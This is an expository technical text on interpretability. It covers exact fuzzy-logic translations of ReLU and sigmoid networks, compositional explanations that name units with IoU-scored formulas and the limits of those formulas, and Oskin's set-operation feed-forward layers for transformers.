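When the weights are rational, the algorithm multiplies a unit's sum by the common denominator of its weights and bias. For a unit with no bias and weights of 0.37 and −0.418, the common denominator is 500. The algorithm replaces this unit with 500 units that have weights of 185 and −209, each with a different bias. Their outputs, each divided by 500, add up to the original output. The real-number version is neater because it can remove a fractional weight in one step. For example, it turns clip(0.71x₁ − 2x₂) into "0.71x₁, but not (x₂ or x₂)". Since "x₂ or x₂" is min(1, 2x₂), the unit outputs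 0 whenever membership in x₂ is at least 0.5.

In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) use Rational Pavelka logic to handle activations outside the range from 0 to 1. This logic is Łukasiewicz logic plus a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as this logic, up to scaling. To translate a network, they choose a bound k and map each value v to (k + v)/2k.

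With k = 10, an activation of 5 becomes a truth value of 0.75, and an activation of 0, the output of an inactive ReLU unit, becomes 0.5. The translation loses nothing, but its truth values are not memberships in the usual sense, where 0 means that a feature is absent. Plain Łukasiewicz logic is too weak for this translation because a network that always outputs 0 would need a formula whose value is always 0.5, and by McNaughton's theorem no such formula exists.

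Heiman and colleagues also cover expressions that multiply variables as well as add them and apply ReLUs. These expressions correspond to a logic that has the product "and" alongside the Łukasiewicz operations. Products can therefore be translated exactly, but the result does not extend to the sigmoids that Oskin applies before multiplying.

### Training the weights towards whole numbers

Another approach avoids fractions by changing how the network learns. Leandro (2018), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, trains clipped units while repeatedly nudging their weights towards −1, 0 or 1. A simple rule then translates many of the units into formulas. Suppose a unit has p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, with the rest 0. If its bias is 1 − p, it is the "and" of the inputs with nonzero weights, with a "not" on each input whose weight is −1.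 If its bias is n, it is the "or" of the same terms.

Units with a bias between these two values can't be read as a single "and" or "or". Leandro's example is clip(x₂ + x₃ − x₁). By McNaughton's theorem, Łukasiewicz logic can express this unit because it is continuous and has integer coefficients. Zhang and Bölcskei's identity gives the formula "((x₃ but not x₁) or x₂) and (x₃ or not x₁)". When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is true if at least two of the statements "not x₁", "x₂" and "x₃" are true. Leandro wrongly concludes from the example that these networks can express more than Łukasiewicz logic, and replaces the unit with shorter formulas such as "x₃ or (x₂ but not x₁)", each of which is wrong for one of the eight combinations of true and false inputs.

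The main test on real data used 8,124 mushroom descriptions labelled edible or poisonous. One network gave the formula "(A2 and A7 but not A5) or (A2 and A4 but not A8)", where each symbol stands for a property such as a particular odour or gill size. This formula misclassified 48 cases, and Leandro gives its accuracy as 98.9%. A longer formula misclassified 32. Another network made no mistakes, but some of its units could not be translated directly into a formula, and the formula that approximated the network misclassified 40 cases. Such units became more common as Leandro demanded higher accuracy.

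*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of forcing weights to whole numbers on six small datasets. Straight-through estimation, which computes the output with rounded weights but applies each training adjustment to unrounded copies, was the most reliable. It produced whole-number weights in every run and had the best overall accuracy.

On MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about classifying robots, another of the three methods produced "not (body shape or jacket colour)", with an accuracy of 97.2%. This formula captures only part of the true rule, although Leandro describes it as capturing the rule. A robot belongs to the target class if it is not octagonal and does not wear a blue jacket, or if it has a green jacket and a sword. Without the second condition, the formula misclassifies 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%, which matches the reported accuracy.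 It may still describe the network exactly.

### How long the formulas become

Each time the extraction algorithm removes an input, it leaves two smaller units to translate, so the formula can double in length. Zhang and Bölcskei measure length by counting variable occurrences, and prove that a unit's formula has at most 2^m − 1 of them, where m is the sum of the absolute values of its integer weights. For weights of 185 and −209, m is 394 and the limit is a number with 119 digits. Actual formulas can be far shorter, but the method does little to limit their length when the weights are fractional.

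The formula's length also depends on the network's depth. Feeding the rise-and-fall function above into itself s times gives a zigzag with 2^s straight pieces. The algorithm extracts a formula with 4^s occurrences of x from a deep network that computes this zigzag by repeating the same small block, or 1,024 occurrences for 32 pieces. For a network with one hidden layer that computes the same zigzag, the formula's length grows roughly as 2^(2^(s+1)). The deep network yields a shorter formula because its layers reuse the same part, and the formula preserves that structure.

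Zhang and Bölcskei also tested the algorithm on random formulas with between 4 and 14 occurrences. They converted each formula into a deep network and then extracted a formula from the network. The extracted formulas were close to the original length. Because these networks were built from formulas, the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on data contains a short formula to recover.

Much of the length comes from repeating a hidden unit's formula wherever a later unit uses it. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids this by giving each unit's output its own variable and adding side conditions that fix the variable's value. The result then grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

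The translation also uses side conditions to represent fractions. For a third of x, it introduces a variable z and requires that "z or z or z" equal x. When x is 1, any z from 1/3 upwards meets this requirement, so a further condition limits z to at most 1/3. A reader of the finished translation must keep track of all these conditions along with the formula.

Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas are not necessarily readable, and see formal verification as a more immediate use. A verifier might prove that no permitted input can push an output above some limit, or that small changes to an input cannot change a classification. The formula must be exact for such a proof, but nobody has to understand it. In their experiments on randomly generated networks, the new method performed substantially better than two earlier ones.

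### One function, many formulas

Different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and so can different formulas. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove that, apart from certain degenerate cases, two networks with integer weights give the same output for every input between 0 and 1 if and only if the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps. The same holds for rational and real weights, with extra axioms for division or multiplication by constants.

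A simple example is the network max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)), which translates as "not not x". The hidden unit computes "not x" and the output unit negates that, so the network returns x for inputs between 0 and 1.

Another axiom, which matters more for naming units, is that "(A but not B) or B" equals "(B but not A) or A", because both equal the larger of the memberships a and b. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, the sums are 0.5 + 0.3 and 0 + 0.8, which are both 0.8. One network might therefore have a unit for "quotation but not heading" and another a unit for "heading but not quotation", and nobody could tell which was which from the outputs alone, because they would be the same on every text.

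The 2026 method keeps a separate formula for each unit and arranges the formulas in the same layers as the network. This arrangement determines the network uniquely, but simplifying the final formula can destroy that information. A shorter equivalent formula may be easier to read but include operations that no unit performs.

### Rules from sigmoid units

An older method gives exact rules for networks with sigmoid units, whatever their weights. *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (Benítez, Castro and Requena, 1997) applies it to networks with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Each hidden unit becomes the condition of a fuzzy rule, and its outgoing weight becomes the rule's output value. The network's output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the degree to which its rule's condition holds.

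At first, each condition is about the weighted sum of all the inputs. To split it into one condition per input, Benítez and colleagues introduced an operator called interactive-or:

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The operator ∗ is useful because sigmoid(x + y) = sigmoid(x) ∗ sigmoid(y). If two inputs contribute 1.39 and −0.85 to the sum, their separate sigmoids are 0.8 and 0.3. The operator combines these into 0.63, which is also the sigmoid of the total contribution, 0.54. An input with a negative weight enters the rule as a "not", because sigmoid(−y) = 1 − sigmoid(y).

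The operator amounts to multiplying the odds of the two memberships, a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b), which is also how probability theory combines independent evidence. Values above 0.5 count as evidence for the conclusion and values below 0.5 count against it. Two memberships of 0.8 give 0.94, two of 0.3 give 0.16, and a membership of 0.5 leaves the other one unchanged. The operator is therefore neither an "or" nor an "and", despite its name. In these rules, 0.5 means something like "no evidence either way" rather than half-membership.

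The rules could also contain conditions that no input can meet. With a weight of 0.1, an input has to reach 22 before its own sigmoid reaches 0.9, which is impossible if the input only runs from 0 to 1. Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) addressed this with a new operator that keeps each condition within its input's range, and also studied networks with more hidden layers. Exact rules can still be long, because every input with a nonzero weight adds a condition.

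### Units as concepts

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, use description logic, a family of logics for stating how concepts relate, for example that every employee is an adult. They treat each unit, including hidden units, as a fuzzy concept, and the unit's activation on an input as that input's degree of membership in the concept. A person can then propose a statement about the units and check it on a chosen set of inputs.

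Let C and D be units whose activations, c and d, lie between 0 and 1. With the Łukasiewicz "if", the truth of "every C is a D" for one input is min(1, 1 − c + d), and its truth for a set of inputs is the lowest of these values. If C and D return 0.9 and 0.8 on one text, 0.4 and 0.7 on another, and 0.6 and 0.1 on a third, the truth values are 0.9, 1 and 0.5. The statement holds to degree 0.5 on these texts, and a fourth text could lower that further. If C always returns 0, the statement is fully true for any D, so the check is informative only if C is active on some of the inputs.

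A weaker kind of statement, "typical Cs are Ds", concerns only the inputs on which C is most active. Giordano and Theseider Dupré use such statements to translate the network's connections as well. A connection of weight 3 from unit D to unit C becomes "typical Cs are Ds" with a weight of 3. They prove that the network's activations fit the resulting collection of statements if every activation function is increasing and has values above 0 and at most 1. Sigmoids meet this condition, but ReLUs do not.

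*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022) tried the method on small trained networks. One had three hidden units and had learned the first MONK's problem with 100% accuracy. The check confirmed that the typical members of its output unit satisfy the formula the network was supposed to learn, and it confirmed formulas for each hidden unit. However, someone has to propose a formula before it can be checked, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré note that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown.

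### What the variables stand for

Exact translation avoids that problem when the inputs have names. Leandro wanted a method that didn't require hidden units to have a meaning, and substitution achieves this because the only variables in the finished formula are the inputs. In the mushroom formula, the inputs are properties that a person can see or smell.

Each feed-forward unit in Oskin's language models reads 768 coordinates, but features correspond to directions rather than single coordinates. Even if the units were ReLUs and the vectors were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an exact formula for one unit could contain hundreds of variables such as "coordinate 412", none of which stands for a recognizable feature. Heiman and colleagues call it debatable whether people find fuzzy logic easy to process even in general. For language models, the larger difficulty is that an exact formula leaves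 its variables unnamed, so their names have to come from evidence about what the network responds to.

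## Naming a unit from labelled examples

One way to name a unit is to compare its activity with examples that people have already labelled. If a unit fires in nearly the same parts of a set of photographs that annotators marked as water, "water" is a reasonable name for it. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, gives each unit the single label that fits best. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the method to logical combinations of labels, such as "water but not blue". These formulas describe which inputs activate a unit and ignore its weights. They are therefore only approximate, unlike an exact translation, but their variables are words that people understand.

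### Matching a formula to a unit

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies images of scenes such as kitchens and airports. Each unit produces a grid of activations covering the image, and they enlarged this grid to the image's size. They used photographs from ADE20k, a dataset in which annotators marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours.

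Each unit has a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all pixels. The unit's mask is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere. Each concept also has a mask, which is 1 wherever annotators applied the label. AND, OR and NOT combine the concept masks by ordinary logic, so each formula has a mask as well. A formula's score is the intersection over union (IoU) of its mask and the unit's mask, which is the number of pixels where both are 1 divided by the number where at least one is.

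Suppose a dataset has 10,000 image patches and a unit fires on 50 of them. Water appears in 200 patches and is blue in 120 of those. The unit fires on 40 of the 80 patches with non-blue water, 5 of the patches with blue water, and 5 patches without water.

| Formula | Patches it covers | Patches where the unit also fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 45 | 45/205 = 0.22 |
| water AND blue | 120 | 5 | 5/165 = 0.03 |
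| water AND NOT blue | 80 | 40 | 40/90 = 0.44 |

Adding "AND NOT blue" excludes 5 patches where the unit fires, but also 115 where it does not, so the score doubles. A real unit in ResNet-18 received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, too many to check one by one. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, and keeps the ten best results. It then repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach a maximum length.

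### What the threshold discards

The masks turn a graded activation into a yes or no. A graded version of IoU would keep the memberships and divide the sum of the minima (the intersection) by the sum of the maxima (the union). The papers on compositional explanations discussed here use the thresholded score, so the following example is only an illustration. It compares two units with the concept "water but not blue", after rescaling their activations from 0 to 1.

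| Patch | Concept | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey river | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Green pond | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Blue-grey sea | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Blue pool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both units and the concept pick out the river and the pond, so both units have an IoU of 1. The graded score is 2.0/2.1 = 0.95 for P and 1.4/2.5 = 0.56 for Q, which ranks the patches differently from the concept. The graded score also depends on the choice of fuzzy operations. With the product family, even a unit identical to the concept would score only 0.54, because "A and A" is then smaller than A.

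Some evidence indicates that the lost information matters. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared scoring methods on units whose correct label is known, such as the output units of a classifier. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation, which uses the graded activations, scored 0.88 and IoU scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that thresholding discards useful information and that no single threshold suits every unit. Graded IoU was not among the 18 metrics they tested.

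### What the 2020 experiments found

Longer formulas fitted better, with the mean IoU rising from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, revealed a detector of sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields. Even then, the formula and the unit overlapped on only about a sixth of the pixels that either covered.

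Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as the contents of a bathroom. Another 28 responded to a visual pattern that the words did not reveal. The remaining 10, about 8% of the units inspected, were set differences like the one for water.

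A second experiment used a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts covered which of 2,000 common words and which parts of speech occurred in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences shared. Mu and Andreas used 10,000 sentence pairs to search for formulas for the units in the last hidden layer.

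Many of these units had learned shortcuts. The formula for one of them starts with a set difference, "the premise contains 'man' but the hypothesis does not", and the unit's weights favour the answer "contradiction". In the image network, accuracy was higher on inputs that activated units with well-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), but in the language network it was lower (−0.60). A simple rule about words cannot settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a spurious pattern.

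Mu and Andreas used the formulas to predict mistakes. One unit fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the network predicted "contradiction". This confirms that the word in the formula can lead to a wrong prediction. But the edit changed the input to every unit, so the result doesn't show that this unit caused the error.

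### Formulas for weaker activations

The 0.5% threshold excludes almost all of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. To speed up the search, they estimated the highest IoU each formula could have and computed the exact IoU only for formulas that could still beat the best one found. This cut the search time for one formula from more than an hour per unit to under two minutes.

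Some units were consistent across the ranges, such as one that responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. But another matches windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if its formulas for any of the five ranges were unrelated, and found that about 85% of units were polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found 31% at the top of the range. Both figures depend on people's judgement of which concepts are related, and La Rosa and colleagues say that theirs is only indicative.

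The weakest activations usually had no meaningful name. Their formulas tended to be lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few lists recurred across many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and got the same kind of formula for every range, which means the search produces such lists when there is nothing to find. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were of this kind.

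That lowest range also had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest activations. Weak activations and common colours both cover much of each image, so they overlap heavily whatever the unit does. IoU scores are therefore comparable only between masks of similar size.

### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards a partial formula that scores poorly, even if adding another concept would have made it the best. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first posted November 2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those it allows.

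Their method divides the pixels into those with exactly one label, called unique, and those with several, called common. For any formula,

IoU = (Iᵤ + I_c) / (N + Eᵤ + E_c)

where N is the number of pixels on which the unit fires. Iᵤ and I_c count the unique and common pixels that the formula covers and on which the unit fires, and Eᵤ and E_c count those that it covers while the unit is silent.

In the example above, if "water" and "blue" are the only labels, the 80 patches of non-blue water are unique and the 120 of blue water are common. For "water", the formula gives (40 + 5)/(50 + 40 + 115) = 0.22. Adding "AND NOT blue" keeps every unique patch and removes the common ones, which gives 40/(50 + 40) = 0.44. Adding "AND blue" keeps the common patches and removes the unique ones, since a patch with only one label can't satisfy both conditions.

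Because each operator has a predictable effect on these counts, the method can calculate an upper limit on the IoU of any formula built from a partial formula. It drops the partial formula if that limit is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach. On a dataset with many overlapping labels, it computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average, compared with nearly 54,000 for the original beam search. It still took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original, because it also had to estimate limits for about 100 million candidates.

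Across three image networks, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Researchers often treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of the corrected DenseNet-161 formulas were probably still poor descriptions.

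In some cases where beam search and the optimal search disagreed, their names for a unit had different meanings but the same IoU. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that part of the name. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the dining room exclusion only to flowers.

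An "optimal" formula is the best only among those the search considers. The search adds one new concept at a time, so it can't build "(A and B) or (C and D)", and the experiments used at most three concepts. The formula is also guaranteed to be optimal only in its overlap with a particular set of labels.

### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

A formula can contain only concepts that are labelled in the dataset. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". The images shown for this unit all contain vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for them, so the formula makes the unit look polysemantic.

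*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels of any concept a user types in. One unit seemed to respond to trade and brand names, but the images suggested shop windows. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose.

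For the strongest activations, formulas based on human annotations and formulas based on the model's annotations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. In other cases, both formulas missed a visual pattern that neither vocabulary could express.

A name can score well but be useless if the labelled photographs don't suit the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin used the general scenes of ADE20k to test a network that classifies bird species. One of the best-fitting concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, although the network's task never involves pool tables. The 100 participants in their user study rated the relevance of explanations from this mismatched dataset at 1.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for explanations from bird photographs with suitable concepts.

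Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that whether a unit is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary, since the set of inputs that activates a unit is itself a concept, whether or not it has a name. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activations using many units, few of which are active at once. They combine units to match a concept, rather than explaining each unit with a combination of concepts. For example, if a unit fires for both tigers and cars, they look for other units that also fire for tigers, so that only tigers activate all of them.

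A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several units are all active has no holes or dents. If the vectors for dogs lie in the middle of the vectors for animals, any such region that contains all the other animals also contains the dogs, so this approach cannot express "animal but not dog".

### Long formulas that fit by accident

Adding a concept with OR can raise the IoU even if the concept has little to do with the unit. Suppose the new concept doesn't overlap with the existing formula, and the unit fires on h of the concept's pixels and doesn't fire on the other e. The numerator of the IoU grows by h and the denominator by e, so the score rises whenever h/e is greater than the current IoU. The lower the current IoU, the easier it is for a weakly related concept to raise it. At the average single-concept score of 0.059, the unit has to fire on only about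 6 pixels of the new concept for every 100 on which it doesn't. For a rare concept, one photograph can be enough to meet that threshold.

Mu and Andreas noticed that almost every unit received a different formula when the formulas were long. With one concept per formula, 42% of the names each belonged to only one unit, and with ten concepts all of them did. They interpret this as specialization. However, with so many possible formulas, two units would rarely receive the same one even if much of each formula were noise.

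Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on how far scores on a sample can differ from the true scores. For IoU, with 95% confidence, the difference is at most

√( ln(2M/0.05) / 2n )

where M is the number of candidate formulas and n is the number of independent examples that activate the unit or satisfy the formula. With 1,105 concepts and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.07 for single concepts, 0.12 for formulas of up to three concepts and 0.20 for up to ten. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. The pixels in a photograph are far from independent, though, so a dataset with millions of pixels gives less protection than its size suggests.

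Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking the formula by scoring it on examples not used in the search, which takes little extra work. Yan and colleagues propose repeating the search on many random resamples of the dataset. A name that ranks first in 95 of 100 runs is more credible than one that ranks first in 30, although a biased dataset could produce the same wrong name every time.

A formula can be empty because most inputs satisfy it, as well as because it matches a unit by chance. One unit in the language-inference network had the formula "the premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'", which most sentence pairs satisfy. Its IoU of 0.59 was among the highest of the examples Mu and Andreas presented, but they called the unit's role unclear. If a unit fires on 59% of inputs, a formula that is true of every input also scores 0.59, so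 an IoU should be compared with the share of inputs that activate the unit.

### Correlated concepts

If two concepts usually appear together, labelled examples may not show which of them activates the unit. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical network for chest X-rays in which a unit seems to detect cloudy areas of the lung but really responds to a particular hospital's markings. If that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases, either name for the unit fits the data.

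The photographs contain many such pairs. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared human and model annotations, they found that about 8% of the concepts conflicted with a concept that appeared in more than 75% of the same activating images. One example is the pair "traffic light" and "road".

Editing images can help distinguish between objects that often appear together. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose names, includes a test in which an image generator removes the named object and leaves the rest of the scene in place. If a unit named "traffic light" stays active after the traffic light is removed, the name is probably wrong. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the labelling model images for contrast as well as images that activate the unit, and reports consistently more faithful labels. For the "traffic light" unit, the contrasting images could show roads without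 traffic lights.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Many researchers have judged names by showing people the images that activate a unit most and asking whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show why this test is flawed, using the example of a unit that fires for pets. Given six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires only for the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits all three, so it passes the test as easily as "pet" does. Checking instead whether the unit fires whenever the concept is present gives "dog" a perfect score. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

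Oikarinen and colleagues applied two checks to 18 metrics. The first deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks. They regard passing as a minimum requirement, and it does not protect against correlated or missing concepts.

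These results affect how to interpret earlier evaluations. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generated images from each proposed name and measured how often they activated the unit more than ordinary images did. This test favours names that are too narrow. For example, the name "dog" can score well for a unit that responds to all pets, because pictures of dogs activate it. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. MILAN, a well-known labelling method, averaged less than 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. All the methods did worse on early layers, whose units tend to respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

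For language models, a common test has a second model predict a unit's activations from its description. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores a description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on text not used to write the description. Correlation preserves the graded activation values, and Oikarinen and colleagues found it reliable as long as the sample is representative. Correlation failed their check for overly broad names when half the examples strongly activated the unit, a common way of sampling to save computation.

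### Behaviour and computation

A unit named "water AND NOT blue" might not receive separate signals for water and blue, even if that formula fits perfectly on new examples. It might instead respond to a greenish-brown, rippled texture that occurs in the same places. A muddy, rippled field would distinguish the two explanations, but if the dataset has no such field, they have the same IoU. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

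*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about a newer method, in which one model describes an internal state in words and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. A successful reconstruction shows that the description identifies the state. It doesn't show whether the description correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the state, because the test never uses those predictions. IoU has the same limitation, since it compares a formula only with the unit's activations.

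## Building set operations into a transformer

In Oskin's negation-capable layer, the NC-FFN, "A but not B" is built into the computation rather than fitted as a label afterwards. Training determines what A and B respond to and what the unit adds to the token's vector.

### From input to output

A set-operation unit has two read rows. It applies the sigmoid, σ, to each row's weighted sum to get the operands A and B. Its two outputs are the intersection, AB, with write column c₁, and the difference, A(1 − B), with write column c₂. The unit adds AB·c₁ + A(1 − B)·c₂ to the token's vector. An operand pair consists of two operands and the outputs they share.

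In the September preprint, Oskin rearranges this sum in a way that shows what each operand does. It equals

A · [B·c₁ + (1 − B)·c₂]

A scales the pair's output, and B sets the mix of the two columns. With A = 0.8 and B = 0.3, the output is 0.8 times a blend of 30% c₁ and 70% c₂. If A is 0, the output is 0 regardless of B. The pair therefore has no output for "B but not A", which would take a second pair with A and B swapped.

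Oskin also tested this arithmetic on a trained model by manually replacing B's read row with one that detects a chosen token, C, while leaving A's unchanged. The intersection output then fired five times more often where C was present than where it was absent, and the difference output was zero wherever C was present. The model's error on unseen text rose only from 3.156 to 3.157. A pair can therefore work as "A but not C" inside a language model if someone supplies C, but this test doesn't establish whether training produces such pairs on its own.

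### The parameter budget

A GELU unit has one read row and one write column, so it has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. An operand pair has two of each, or 3,072 weights, so a designer can swap two GELU units for one pair, or the reverse, without changing the size of the model.

| Layer | GELU units | Operand pairs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | 3,072 | 0 | 4,718,592 |
| NC-FFN, June | 2,304 | 384 | 3,538,944 + 1,179,648 = 4,718,592 |
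| Set operations only, September | 0 | 1,536 | 4,718,592 |

Set operations produce a quarter of the hidden values in the June layer. The 384 pairs have 768 outputs, and GELU units produce the rest, so the total is still 3,072. Oskin kept the GELU units because layers made only of set operations failed to train at that stage.

A pair uses the same resources as two GELU units but is less flexible. Two GELU units can respond to unrelated features, such as commas and German surnames, whereas the outputs of a pair always add up to A, so the pair provides one feature and a way of dividing it. Oskin suggests that separate features are more useful than products for ordinary text, and that this explains why the June model was slightly worse at grammar than its GELU counterpart.

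### Starting from nothing and falling back to a gate

Oskin initializes the write columns of all the set-operation outputs to zero. The layer therefore begins as a GELU layer with 2,304 units, and the pairs influence predictions only after training has moved their columns away from zero. On the first step, training can change the pairs' write columns but not their read rows, because any change in A or B is multiplied by a column of zeros.

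A second adjustment deals with scale, since a GELU unit can return 5 or 50, while a product of memberships never exceeds 1. Oskin divides each block's values by their root mean square (a measure of their typical size at that token) and multiplies them by one learned constant. This brings the two blocks to a similar scale, but it also makes a membership's effect depend on the other values in its block. Before the constant is applied, an output of 0.24 becomes 2 in a block with a typical size of 0.12 and 0.5 in a block with a typical size of 0.48. The membership has the same meaning in both cases, but the model adds four times as much of the write column in the first.

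Training can also switch off the logic in a pair. If B's read row shrinks towards zero, B approaches σ(0) = 0.5, where each unit simply detects A. The pair then acts as a plain gate, writing A times the average of its two columns. Any other constant value of B also gives a plain gate, but weights the two columns differently.

Oskin counts this fallback as an advantage because a pair can still be useful where two-operand logic is not. However, a pair acting as a gate uses 3,072 weights for one feature, twice the 1,536 that a GELU unit uses.

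### Gated and bilinear relatives

Multiplying two weighted sums inside a feed-forward layer is an established idea. A gated linear unit, or GLU, passes one sum through a sigmoid and multiplies the other sum by the result. As Oskin recounts, Dauphin and colleagues used these units in 2017, and in 2020 Noam Shazeer found that several variants improve transformers of a given size. One of Shazeer's variants, the bilinear unit, multiplies the two sums without the sigmoid. Many current language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, use gated layers. In the July preprint on training, Oskin describes the set-operation units as "mechanically, gated bilinear units in the GLU family".

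The table uses the sums from the earlier example, 1.39 for A and −0.85 for B. The last column shows the result of changing the sign of every weight in B's read row. "Sigmoid-bilinear" is Oskin's control, which applies a sigmoid to both sums of a bilinear unit.

| Unit | Formula | Output | After flipping B's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU, gated by B | 1.39 × σ(−0.85) | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Bilinear | 1.39 × (−0.85) | −1.18 | 1.18 |
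| Sigmoid-bilinear | σ(1.39) × σ(−0.85) | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Operand pair | AB and A(1 − B) | 0.24 and 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.24 |

Bounded outputs are easier to interpret than signed ones. When a unit's value is negative, the layer subtracts its write column, so the unit suppresses the tokens that the column would otherwise promote. Oskin found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in gated models from other developers had negative values. Naming those components from their write columns without checking the sign would pick out the wrong tokens. The outputs of an operand pair are never negative, although its write columns can still contain negative numbers.

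The fallback to a plain gate also depends on the sigmoid. If a bilinear unit's second row shrinks to zero, the unit's output is zero. Oskin concludes that a bilinear unit has no useful single-operand mode except squaring its input. That may be too strong, because a bilinear unit would have a nearly constant second factor if it read a direction along which the layer's input hardly varies. Oskin built constants from such a direction for the September edits, but those models were not bilinear, so this is only a possibility.

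### Do the relatives lack negation?

Oskin says that gated and bilinear units structurally lack a bounded, positive way to express "A but not B". This is right for the bilinear unit, because flipping the sign of B's row only flips the sign of the output, which the write column could do anyway.

The sigmoid matters because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). Flipping the sign of B's row turns B into exactly "not B", so a sigmoid-bilinear unit can compute A(1 − B) with no special term for negation. A standard GLU's gate can also represent "not B", as in the 0.97 above, but it multiplies an unbounded sum instead of a bounded A, so the result is not a membership.

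The operand pair saves weights when a model needs both AB and A(1 − B). A sigmoid-bilinear unit has two read rows and one write column, or 2,304 weights, so computing both outputs takes two units and 4,608 weights. An operand pair computes both with 3,072. If the model needs only the difference, A(1 − B), a sigmoid-bilinear unit uses fewer weights.

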